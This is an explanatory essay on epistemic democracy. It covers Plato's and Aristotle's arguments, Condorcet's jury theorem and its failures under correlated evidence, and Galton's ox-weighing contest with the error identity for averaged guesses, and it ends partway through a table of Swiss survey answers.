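# Epistemic democracy: whether many uninformed opinions can beat expert judgement, and when democracy protects against tyranny

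## What it would mean for the many to know better than the few

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy deserves support at least partly because it tends to reach correct or good decisions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends majority rule on this ground in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Most people who hold the view also value democracy for treating citizens as equals, but they doubt that equal treatment would be enough if the decisions were reliably bad. The opposing proposal is epistocracy, which is any system that gives knowledgeable people more political power than others.

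Suppose the government of a country with a low coast must decide whether to build a storm barrier across its main estuary. It could ask all twenty million voters in a referendum or leave the choice to ten specialists, such as hydrologists, engineers and an economist. Most people would expect the specialists to choose better, and for much of the problem that is probably true. But suppose the government, once it has the money and some emergency powers, gives the contracts to ministers' relatives and jails the journalists who report it. The specialists' expertise is of little use in stopping the government, which can also dismiss them. Voters who could not explain what a storm surge is may still notice that their rulers are robbing them, and where elections work they can vote the government out.

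So asking whether the many do better than the few combines two questions, who is more likely to choose well and who can stop a ruler who abuses power. A public might be poor at judging barriers and still be a good safeguard against tyranny, meaning rule by people who can abuse others and whom nobody can peacefully check or remove. It might also judge barriers well but have no way to remove anyone from power.

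The modern debate began with a version of this split. As Schwartzberg (2015) recounts in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, the political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that vote results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal a popular will, and that elections exist so that voters can remove officials. The philosopher Joshua Cohen answered in 1986 that a vote could still be evidence of what the common good requires. He held that there is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on the vote, that voters express beliefs about what meets that standard and not merely what they want for themselves, and that they adjust those beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

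### What a correct decision could be

People find the standard of correctness the hardest part to accept. "Correct" can mean several things, and the decision about the barrier involves all of them. Whether the seabed will carry the piers is a matter of fact. How high the worst surge of the next fifty years will be is a forecast. Whether a barrier protects more homes for the money than higher dykes is a question about which policy serves a stated aim. Whether it is just to tax hill farmers for it, or to leave three villages on the seaward side, is a moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) divides the facts that make decisions correct into logical, empirical and normative ones, and many social decisions depend on more than one kind. For example, a parliament that votes more money for hospitals has to be right about both what the money will do and what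 matters.

A common objection is that politics has no correct answers. On this view, people have different interests and values, and a vote settles whose will prevail, so the result can't be true or false. Few would raise this objection to the question about the seabed. It has more force for the tax on hill farmers, and Schwartzberg thinks such questions about ends may make up most of the work of democracy.

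The usual reply is that epistemic democrats need to assume much less about moral truth than the objection supposes. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund requires only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that some laws are unjust has already granted moral truth in this sense. Moral facts need not exist apart from human beings either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a society may have constructed its own values, provided it did so before the vote in question. But "correct" cannot just mean "whatever the majority chose", since then no majority could be wrong and it would be empty to say that majorities tend to be right. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), Estlund explains that the standard need only be independent of the actual procedure. It could be what citizens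 would agree to in some ideal discussion that never takes place.

That seems to answer the objection in its blunt form, but two difficulties remain. One is that voters often face a badly defined question. In a presidential election, it is unclear whether they should say who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Until somebody settles that, we can't say what a correct result would be.

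The other difficulty is checking whether the many do know better. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares this to a problem early chemists faced. They had to know the true temperature to trust a thermometer, but they needed a thermometer they could trust to know the temperature. Similarly, we would have to know that an election was reliable to know that its result was just, and the other way round. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, turns a similar worry into a dilemma. If a town's decision to build a bridge depends entirely on whether the design is stable, and the town engineer can tell, a vote would be pointless. But where nobody has the engineer's kind of authority, nobody can certify that voting gets the answer right.

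Hannon (2025), in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, thinks epistemic democrats can escape this problem. One way is calibration, which means checking how democratic procedures perform on questions whose answers are not much disputed, then extrapolating to harder ones. This is sensible, but a crowd's success at forecasting surges gives us some reason to trust its next forecast and rather less reason to trust its view of the hill farmers. Another way is to use a lower standard, which avoids most of the trouble. Hardly anyone disputes that a government has failed if it lets its people starve or murders them, so we don't need to agree on a theory of justice before asking whether democracies avoid these failures.

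### Epistemic and procedural defences

A purely procedural defence of democracy does not need a standard of correctness. On this view, democratic decisions are legitimate because the procedure treats citizens fairly, usually by giving each an equal say, regardless of how good the results are. The view is attractive in a country whose citizens disagree about justice, because they may be able to agree on how to decide even when they cannot agree on what a good decision would be.

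Estlund has a simple argument against the view that only fairness matters. If that were true, we could keep the same candidates or proposals and replace the final vote with a random draw. This would be cheaper, and everyone would have an equal chance of changing the outcome, because nobody could change it. Yet almost nobody would accept laws made this way. A natural explanation is that we expect people's opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent, and so expect a vote to do better than chance.

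Proceduralists can answer, as Schwartzberg does, that a coin toss suits cases in which we want no reasons to count, whereas political decisions ought to respond to reasons. A fair political procedure would therefore let citizens form considered judgements and then weigh those judgements equally. Schwartzberg calls this "judgment democracy", and it does without an independent standard of correctness. Estlund had already argued that this kind of position is unstable, because if a procedure is good for recognising better reasons, something outside the procedure must make those reasons better. His argument is strong against anyone who values discussion for letting the better argument win, but weaker against Schwartzberg, who values the equal respect shown to citizens as judges, whether or not the better argument wins.

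Estlund combines the two defences, using the jury trial as his model. A jailer who privately knows that the jury has convicted an innocent person still has a duty, within limits, not to open the cell. The duty holds even though the verdict is wrong, but it would not hold if juries drew lots, so it depends on trials having some tendency to get things right. Estlund argues that democratic laws bind people in the same way. Democracy has to be more accurate than a random choice and the most accurate of the methods that reasonable citizens could all accept, even if some other method would be more accurate.

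This last condition keeps the ten specialists from taking over. As Estlund notes, people who know better than others what should be done seem to have a special claim to power. Many people fear this conclusion, so they deny that politics has right answers. Estlund grants that some people know better but disputes that this entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if one church has the true account of God's will, it does not follow that its clergy may rule people who reasonably doubt it.

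### Plato's ship and Aristotle's feast

The case for the few is about as old as democracy. In Book VI of *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato has Socrates describe a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than anyone aboard but a little deaf, short-sighted, and not much of a navigator. Readers usually take the captain to be the people, and the sailors to be politicians competing for their favour. Each sailor claims the right to steer, though none has learned how. They insist that navigation cannot be taught, and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can. They beg the captain for the helm, kill rivals or throw them overboard, drug the captain, and sail on, feasting on the stores. They call anyone who is clever at helping them seize control a pilot, and the person who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing.

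Socrates tells the story to explain why philosophers seem useless in existing cities, and he blames those who will not use them. The comparison assumes that governing is a single skill, that people can learn it, and that few have. It also takes the ship's destination for granted, though skill at navigation would not settle a disagreement among the passengers about where to go. The pilot must also be honest. Plato argues that a true philosopher would be truthful and free of greed, but in the same book Socrates warns that the most gifted natures turn out the worst when they are badly educated. Anyone who gives the pilot sole command therefore needs to be sure of his character, because the parable includes no way to take command back.

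A generation later, Aristotle argued in *Politics* III.11 that ordinary people may together be better than the few best, as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner at one person's expense. He thought the many judge music and poetry well because some understand one part and some another. On this view, different people know different things, and there is some way of combining what they know. For the barrier, this would mean combining the engineer's knowledge with that of the farmer who knows which fields flood first and the nurse who knows which patients could not leave in a night.

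Aristotle considers an objection like Plato's, that only a doctor can judge a doctor. He replies that some products are best judged by those who use them. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This reply is strongest on the question of abuse, where what matters is whether people can tell how their rulers are treating them. But Aristotle doubted that the argument held for every multitude, and he mentions with approval the arrangement of the Athenian lawgiver Solon, under which the people elected officials and held them to account but did not hold office individually. Scholars still dispute how much of a democrat this makes him. Schwartzberg reviews the arguments, including one over whether the guests at Aristotle's shared feast brought dishes or money, and a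 more important one over whether the many are supposed to discuss things or only pool what each already knows.

Plato and Aristotle also disagreed about how crowds behave. Aristotle thought it unlikely that a great number of people would all get into a passion and go wrong at the same moment. Plato describes this happening in an assembly or theatre, where the crowd shouts and claps until the rocks echo, and the noise sweeps a young man into thinking whatever the public thinks.

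### Competence, independence and error

A few terms help in stating that disagreement. Suppose some villagers upstream of the barrier have to judge the river's height.

*Competence* is the probability that a person answers a given kind of question correctly. A villager who correctly judges whether the water is above the two-metre mark on seven days out of ten has a competence of 0.7 on that question. The same villager may do no better than a coin toss when judging what the barrier will cost.

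Two people's judgements are *independent* if knowing whether one person is right doesn't help us predict whether the other is. Two villagers who read separate gauges are nearly independent, but if they read the same gauge, a fault in it will mislead them both, even if they never meet. A secret ballot helps only partly, because it keeps voters from copying one another's votes but they may all have read the same newspaper.

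*Random error* consists of mistakes that scatter in different directions and so tend to cancel out. If the river stands at 2.0 metres and five villagers say 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, four of them are wrong, but the average of all five is exactly right. *Shared error* is a mistake that many people make in the same direction. If all five rely on a gauge that reads 0.3 metres too high, their average is 2.3, and asking a million more people who rely on that gauge will not bring it down. Specialists can share errors too, for example when ten hydrologists use the same computer model and so repeat its faults.

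*Aggregation* means combining separate judgements by a rule such as majority vote, mean or median (the middle value). The choice of rule can change the result. If the last villager mistakenly writes 4.2 instead of 2.2, the mean of the original five figures rises to 2.4 while the median stays at 2.0.

*Deliberation* means exchanging reasons and information before judging or voting. A retired lock-keeper who remembers that workmen set the gauge too high can correct an error the whole village shares, which averaging the villagers' estimates would not do. If he misremembers, he can introduce a new shared error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deliberation usually improves judgement, though groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow bad leaders. Enlightened and populist democracy differ in large part over how much deliberation a vote needs. In enlightened democracy,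 equal citizens decide after information, discussion and review have had a chance to correct their first opinions, while populist democracy carries out the majority's present will with few limits or delays.

"Uninformed" can describe voters who guess at random, voters who know a little and voters who have been misled. If a thousand people vote on the barrier and only a hundred know the right answer, the result depends on which kind the other nine hundred are. If they guess at random, about 450 will vote each way, and the hundred will almost always tip the vote to the right side. If they know a little, so that each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the right side is even more likely to win. Under suitable conditions they would not even need the hundred, since Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a large enough number of slightly competent voters can become very reliable.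 But if a ministry has published a false cost estimate and six in ten of the nine hundred now lean the wrong way, only about 360 of them will vote correctly. The hundred bring the total to 460, and the wrong side wins. Adding more voters misled by the same estimate makes the mistake more certain. The same person may guess about the concrete, know something about the floods and be misled about the price. If a survey finds that most voters cannot answer basic questions about the barrier, we know that they lack knowledge, but not yet which way they will err.

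## Condorcet's jury theorem: when numbers make up for weak judgement

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political reformer, was the first to use probability to work out what happens when many people of modest judgement vote. He wrote his 1785 essay on the mathematics of majority decisions to help design courts and assemblies whose decisions people would have good reason to accept, not to argue that everyone should have the vote. The hardest case was the criminal court, where he had to work out how many judges should sit and how large a majority they should need to convict, so that an innocent defendant would face only a tiny risk. The answer depends on how often each judge is right, so Condorcet treated a judge's vote as an event with a probability, like the toss of a weighted coin.

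Later writers mostly ignored this work until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s. Black did not think elections had correct answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and the philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for the mathematics to apply. Many epistemic democrats adopted the theorem anyway, because it seems to show that a large electorate can be nearly infallible even if its members do hardly better than chance.

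### The theorem and why it holds

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original premises. One of two options is correct, everyone votes for one option, and the majority wins. All voters have the same competence *p*, which is above one half, and their judgements are independent. Another premise, usually unstated, is that people vote for the option they believe to be correct.

Given all this, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (from one odd number to the next, to avoid ties), and it approaches 1 as the group becomes very large. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability is

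P(n) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose those *k* voters, and the rest is the probability that they are right and the others are wrong. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

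A majority of three does better than a single voter because the other two correct her mistakes more often than they outvote her when she is right. They overrule her only if they agree with each other and disagree with her. The probability that they are right and she is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. The probability that they are wrong and she is right is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the group's gain in accuracy over one person.

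The correct side's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of that number. If 100 people vote and each is right 51% of the time, the expected lead is two votes, but it typically varies by about ten either way, so the result is largely chance. With 10,000 such voters, the expected lead is 200 votes and the typical variation only 100, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

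When competence is below one half, the same arithmetic makes a larger electorate less likely to be right. If each of the 10,000 voters is right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. At exactly one half, the size of the electorate makes no difference. Goodin points out that if a large electorate satisfying the premises splits 60 to 40, its average competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4, but we cannot tell which from the result alone.

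### How many weak judges match one good one

Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time. If ordinary voters are each right 51% of the time and err independently, it takes about 1,770 of them to do as well by majority vote. If they are right 55% of the time, about 70 are enough, and at 60%, about 17.

These figures depend on how much the vote varies by chance. For a majority to be right 80% of the time, the expected lead of correct votes over incorrect ones has to be about 0.84 times its standard deviation, which gives n ≈ 0.84² × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)². The number of voters needed is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the square of each voter's edge over chance, p − ½. Cutting that edge from five percentage points to one multiplies the number of voters needed by about 25.

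For a country, 1,770 voters is a small number, which explains much of the theorem's appeal. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that the majority among 100,000 independent voters at 51% would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. But people easily overestimate smaller crowds. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, describes the majority among 1,000 people at 51% as almost certain to be right, although the formula gives a probability of just under 75%. Estlund is correct, though, that an edge can be too slight to be useful. At 50.00000001%, it would take nearly 18 billion billion voters to match the expert.

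### What a vote is worth as evidence

The same comparison can start from the votes after the count. Suppose that options A and B seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand, and that *a* people have now voted for A and *b* for B. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. If B is correct, it is (1 − p)ᵃpᵇ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of A:

(p / (1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

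The result depends only on the lead, *a* − *b*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each vote for A adds ln(p/(1 − p)) and each vote for B subtracts it. This quantity, the log-odds, measures how much evidence one vote provides.

A vote from someone who is right 51% of the time has an evidential weight of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. The opinion of the expert, who is right 80% of the time, has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which is about 35 times as much. A lead of 35 votes among the 51% voters is therefore about as strong as the expert's opinion, whether the vote is 35 to 0 or 500,035 to 500,000. A group of 1,770 such voters is expected to produce a lead of about 35, which is 2% of 1,770.

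The close agreement is partly luck. It takes about 4,100 voters to match an expert who is right 90% of the time. Their expected lead is 82, but a lead of 55 would already be as strong evidence as the expert's opinion. We use the number of voters to calculate how often their majority will be right over many votes, some close and some lopsided, and the lead to calculate how far to trust one result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but after an 8–6 split the probability that it is right is only 84.5%.

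When voters differ in competence, each vote should count in proportion to the log-odds that the voter is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five people who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because their vote for A is evidence for B. Equal votes are best when voters are equally competent and neither option was more likely beforehand. Otherwise, an equally weighted majority vote discards some of the information in the votes.

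### When weaker members join

Equal weights can also make a larger group less accurate. If two people who are right 55% of the time join the expert who is right 80% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time, even though all three are better than chance. This happens because the newcomers too often outvote the expert when the expert is right. Accuracy eventually recovers as more people at 55% join, but it takes about sixty of them to bring it back to 80%. Log-odds weights would have prevented the initial drop, but only because the first two newcomers could never have overruled the expert.

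If each new member is less competent than the last, and competence falls quickly enough towards one half, the majority's accuracy can also fall towards that of a coin toss. This can't happen if everyone's competence stays above some minimum higher than one half, such as 51%. A large enough group then still approaches certainty, though its accuracy may fall for a while as it grows. Condorcet himself feared that a very large assembly would contain too many unenlightened members to be trusted with difficult questions.

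Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, adds that the size of an electorate may affect its members' competence. A fixed budget for informing the public buys less for each voter as the electorate grows, and people in a large electorate may leave the thinking to others. Large groups can tolerate some of this decline, but if voters are independent, their edge over chance must shrink more slowly than one over the square root of their number. Otherwise, random variation in the vote can outweigh the correct option's expected lead.

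The mathematics supports unequal votes, and so rule by the few, only to the extent that somebody can measure competence on the questions to be decided. Nobody knows each citizen's log-odds of being right, and a proxy such as a university degree may be misleading. Giving extra weight to the wrong people produces worse decisions than giving everyone the same weight.

### Common evidence

Independence is the premise most likely to fail in an electorate, and a secret ballot does little to protect it when voters share the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists all see the same figures, which make the banks look much healthier than they are. They may also share a mistaken theory of how the figures fit together. If one economist turns out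 to be wrong, we have reason to suspect the figures, and so to expect the others to be wrong too.

Suppose the public evidence helps on 90% of questions, where each voter is right with probability 0.6, and misleads on the other 10%, where each is right with probability 0.4. Voters read the evidence separately and never discuss it. The majority of a large electorate will be right on almost all of the first kind of question and wrong on almost all of the second, so its reliability approaches 0.9 but never exceeds it. We would wrongly conclude that a large electorate is almost infallible if we put a voter's average accuracy over all questions, 0.58, into Condorcet's formula. No crowd of these voters can match an expert who is right 92% of the time. To do that well, the expert must have information, or a way of reading it, that the voters lack.

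The correlation that causes this is so weak that someone comparing pairs of voters would probably miss it. Learning that one voter was right raises the probability that another was right from 58% to about 58.6%. But the correlation's effect on the majority's reliability grows with the number of voters. In a committee of three, the majority is right 61.8% of the time, against 61.9% if the votes were independent. With 101 voters the figures are about 88% and 95%, and with millions they are 90% and practically 100%.

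The margin of victory doesn't reveal the mistake either, because a large electorate splits about 60 to 40 on both kinds of question. If 1,000 people vote and one side leads by 200, the formula for independent voters implies that the winning side is virtually certain to be right, but the correct probability is 90%.

Correlation does not always have this effect. Pivato proves that very large groups can still converge on the truth if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their errors move together, shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This is possible where people mainly influence a few neighbours. It cannot happen in the example above, because every new voter reads the same evidence. Villagers who each have their own river gauge, or doctors who each run a separate test on a patient, come closer to providing the new evidence the theorem requires, though something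 about the patient's body could still distort all the test results at once.

### The tension between independence and competence

The obvious way to restore independence is to hold the common evidence fixed. Given the figures that the economists all saw, their remaining mistakes may well be independent, since one might have misread a table and another might have been tired. But we can then no longer assume that each economist is more likely to be right than wrong. Economists may be right on most questions about recessions and still be likely to be wrong when the figures are misleading.

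The two main premises are hard to justify together. Averaged over all questions, voters are plausibly right more often than not, but their votes are correlated. If we take one question with its evidence, the votes may be independent, but voters may be worse than chance. In the example, the average of 0.58 satisfies the competence premise, but the votes are not independent. Treating the two kinds of question separately restores independence, but competence is then only 0.4 on one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we are almost never justified in assuming both premises at once for real decisions.

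Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised theorem takes the second course and weakens the competence premise to fit. It assumes that votes are independent given the problem, meaning the correct answer and everything that influences more than one voter. It also assumes that all voters are equally competent on any one problem, and that this competence "tends to exceed" one half. This means that, across problems, competence is at least as likely to be any given amount above one half as the same amount below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as likely as one of 0.4.

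Under these premises, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. As the group grows, the majority's reliability approaches the share of problems on which voters are better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. If voters are better than chance on 80% of problems and worse than chance on the other 20%, it approaches 0.8.

The premise about competence is weaker than Condorcet's in one respect, but it is still restrictive. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example that violates it, in which half of all problems are easy and each voter gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are slightly misleading, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.49. A single voter is then right 74% of the time, which looks like high competence. But a majority vote among 10,000 people is right only about half the time, because the majority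 is almost certain to be wrong on the misleading problems. Applying the revised theorem to a country would therefore require knowing how often its voters face misleading evidence and how strongly it misleads them, which a survey of their average knowledge would not measure.

The revision also changes how governments and citizens can improve decisions. In Condorcet's version, education hardly matters in a large electorate, since the majority is already almost infallible, and discussion seems harmful because it makes opinions more alike. In the revised version, education and discussion can both raise the limit on the majority's accuracy by making misleading problems rarer. Discussion need not violate the new independence premise, since the evidence that people share becomes part of the problem they all face.

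### Estlund's doubts and more than two options

Estlund thinks the jury theorem is the wrong support for epistemic democracy. He objects that voters often have more than two options, and even if they choose well between two candidates, an earlier stage may have eliminated the best one. His more serious doubt is whether voters do better than chance. People hold more or less systematic views, and if the system is bad they can be wrong repeatedly. In a society with widespread racist or sexist beliefs, flipping a coin could produce better decisions on matters of race or sex than voting would.

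Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that steady incompetence is unstable, because anyone who discovered that they were usually wrong could improve by reversing their judgements. This is true of people who track their results, as weather forecasters can. The argument is much weaker for prejudice, because prejudiced people do not normally think they are wrong, and many moral questions have no record of right and wrong answers that would persuade them. Only evidence about a particular subject can show how often voters share mistakes on it. Estlund can leave this question open because his theory requires only that democracy do modestly better than chance.

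Having more than two options is less of an obstacle. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extend the theorem to votes among several options in which the one with the most votes wins. The result holds even when voters are right less than half the time, provided each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If each of 1,000 independent voters chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and two wrong options with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option comes first about 97% of the time, because the mistaken votes are split. If more of those mistaken votes went to the leading wrong option, raising its probability from 0.35 to 0.45, it would almost always win a large vote. The extension also doesn't resolve Estlund's point about elimination, since no voting rule can select an option that isn't on the ballot.

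The framing of the options also matters. Most people might recognise that the climate will warm, but few could choose correctly between a rise of exactly 2.3 degrees and any other figure. If the very specific answer is correct, each voter will probably reject it, and adding voters will make a wrong majority more likely. The problem is much smaller when the two options are about equally specific, as with two named candidates.

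Finally, voters may instead be judging which option is better for themselves. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, a majority can still find the option that is better for most people, even if nobody is trying to. People who know little about policy may know more about how it affects them. But an option that slightly benefits 51% of people and ruins the other 49% would also win such a vote.

### Discussion and imitation

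Dietrich and Spiekermann's hopes for discussion depend on what people exchange. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) gives conditions under which sharing true evidence turns a correct majority into a wrong one. For example, suppose six pieces of evidence favour the correct verdict and four favour the other, and each juror has seen three of the ten at random. In a large jury, most will at first vote correctly. If discussion then brings out all four contrary pieces, every juror knows of four reasons for the wrong verdict and at most three for the right one, so the whole jury changes its mind. With nobody left to disagree, the discussion ends. If jurors have seen more evidence at the start, some may still disagree, and the discussion can continue until the remaining evidence brings the majority back to the correct verdict.

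People who merely copy one another also lose some of the advantage of numbers. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, study a model in which a few leaders never change their minds. The other voters start without any information and repeatedly consult a leader or another voter at random. Suppose three leaders support the correct option and two the wrong one. If voters consulted only the leaders, each would be right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and a large majority would be nearly certain to be right. If they also consult one another, and always copy whoever they consult, each is still right 60% of the time, but their majority is right only about 69% of the time, however many voters there are.

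If voters do the opposite of what they hear even occasionally, the accuracy of a very large electorate falls to one half. This drastic result depends partly on the model's set-up, in which the number of leaders stays at five while the electorate grows without limit, so random variation in the other votes swamps the leaders' slight lean towards the truth. The simulations may be more informative about electorates of moderate size. In networks of 501 voters with about eight contacts each, majorities did worse when a few people had very many contacts and better when people were linked only to near neighbours. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) likewise notes that positive correlation can weaken or even reverse the advantage of numbers, while some kinds of negative correlation strengthen it. Voters in Braha and de Aguiar's model never give reasons, so it measures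 how much imitation harms accuracy and is only weak evidence against deliberation.

### Strategic voting and abstention

Even people who only want the right result may have a reason not to vote for what they believe. Suppose one of nine jurors thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. But then four competent people think the defendant is innocent, which should make her less sure, so perhaps she should vote to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all believed guilty. The reasoning fails if everyone follows it, because it assumes that the other eight vote sincerely. It probably has little effect in a national election, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote sincerely outweighs it.

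That small chance causes a different problem when voting takes effort. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) assumes that people vote only if they think their chance of deciding the result is worth the effort. If they estimate that chance accurately, only people for whom voting takes no effort turn out in a very large electorate. The side with more of these voters wins, even if most of the population prefers the other.

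Real turnout is much higher than this, so Meir and Ghalme also consider voters who feel that their vote counts whenever the race looks close, however many others are voting. Turnout can then settle at a level where the two sides are nearly tied. Whether the better option wins depends on how its lead compares with the random variation in the vote, as in Condorcet's original theorem. If the lead grows faster than the square root of the population, the better option becomes practically certain to win. If it grows more slowly, the result approaches a coin toss. If it grows at the same rate, some risk of an upset remains however large the population. In one example, 60% of the population prefers the better option, which would be sure to win a large election if everyone voted. With abstention, its chance of winning at the stable level of turnout approaches only about 95%.

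## Galton's ox: averaging many guesses

The jury theorem applies to votes for one option or another, but the answer to many political questions is a quantity, such as what a storm barrier will cost. A crowd can answer these by averaging its guesses. Errors then have a size as well as a direction, so one guess that is far too high can offset several that are slightly too low.

The best-known example comes from the 1906 West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Visitors could buy a card for sixpence and write down a guess of what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing (the removal of the hide, the head and other parts), and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He reported in *Nature* in March 1907 that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true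 weight 1,198, an error of less than 1%. He thought this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

Both figures are slightly wrong, though people still repeat them, as Dietrich and List (2026) do in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked them against Galton's papers. The organiser's letter gives the weight as 1,197 pounds, and the middle guess of the 787 was 1,208, so the median was 11 pounds too high. Galton apparently miscopied the weight, saw that his figures didn't agree, and altered the median rather than the weight. The mean was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. Galton published it only after a reader asked about it, and because he had the wrong weight, he apparently never learned that it was correct.

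The mean was exactly right partly by luck. Even if the guesses had been independent and free of shared error, the mean of 787 guesses this scattered would typically miss by about two pounds. One entrant also guessed 1,197 and won the contest, so the mean only tied with the best individual guess.

### How much the entrants knew

Galton's entrants were fairly well informed. They included butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert at judging cattle, and Galton noted that the fee discouraged jokers and the prize encouraged people to try. About half of the guesses were between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, within roughly 3% of the true weight. People who had never bought or sold an animal would be unlikely to come so close. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, recount an early objection that the guesses reflected the opinion of experts rather than of the people.

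The contest is therefore good evidence that averaging can improve the judgements of people with relevant experience, but much weaker evidence about voters who know almost nothing about what they are voting on.

### The error identity

Whenever we average a set of guesses, the following is exactly true:

squared error of the crowd's mean = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses.

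The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 120 and 130. Their mean is 105, which is wrong by 5, so its squared error is 25. The individual errors are 20, 10, 20 and 30, and their squares average 450. The guesses are 25, 15, 15 and 25 away from their mean, so their variance is 425. The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the guesses minus their variance, or 450 − 425 = 25.

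A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean guess can never be larger than the members' average squared error, however bad their guesses are. If the members disagree at all, the mean's squared error is strictly smaller, because some of their errors offset one another. In Galton's contest, a typical entrant was about 62 pounds out, but the errors cancelled completely. The mean's error was zero, so the average squared error equalled the variance.

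But the identity compares the mean with the average member, not with the best member or an outside expert. In the example, the mean happens to be closer to the truth than all four guesses, but a specialist who guessed 102 would be closer still. If the truth were 90 instead of 100, the same four guesses would have the same mean and variance, but the mean would be off by 15, one person would be exactly right, and the person who guessed 80 would also be closer than the mean. A few wildly wrong guesses can even make the mean less accurate than most of the individual guesses. In one economic forecast that Reia and Fontanari examined, four of the 39 forecasters were so far off that about 85% of the group were more accurate than the average.

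Under this identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, more varied guesses make a crowd more accurate only if the individual errors stay the same size. If the person who guessed 130 says 170 instead, the variance rises from 425 to 1,225, but the average squared error rises from 450 to 1,450, and the mean is now wrong by 15 instead of 5. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the same point, that the identity holds whether or not variety helps. In the forecasts that Reia and Fontanari studied, groups that disagreed more tended to have larger collective errors, probably because hard questions cause both.

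### Errors that go together

How accurate a large crowd becomes depends on whether its members' errors are connected. Suppose that each person's error consists of a constant bias *b*, which everyone shares, and a variable part with variance σ². If the variable parts of any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the mean of *n* guesses is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With no bias and no correlation, this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as people join. With a correlation of 0.1, it can't fall below 0.1σ², the figure for ten independent judges, however many people join. A hundred people do about as well as nine independent judges. If each person's error is typically about 60 pounds, even a huge crowd will typically miss by about 19 pounds, and a butcher who typically misses by 15 will do better.

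However many people guess, averaging leaves the bias in full, as with the villagers' faulty gauge. In a single contest, it doesn't remove correlated error either, so the difference between the two shows only over many contests. An ox with an unusually thick coat might lead most entrants to guess too high one year, and a lean-looking one might lead them to guess too low the next. These correlated errors could cancel over the years, but if everyone forgot that dressing removes the hide, the mean would be too high every time.

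### Mean or median

Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. In his contest the mean was more accurate, but some questions produce a few enormous guesses that ruin it. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about Switzerland. These are the averages of their first answers:

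| Question | True value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | 184 | 2,644 | 130 |
| Length of the border with Italy | 734 | 1,959 | 300 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 10,000 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Rapes in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 250 |
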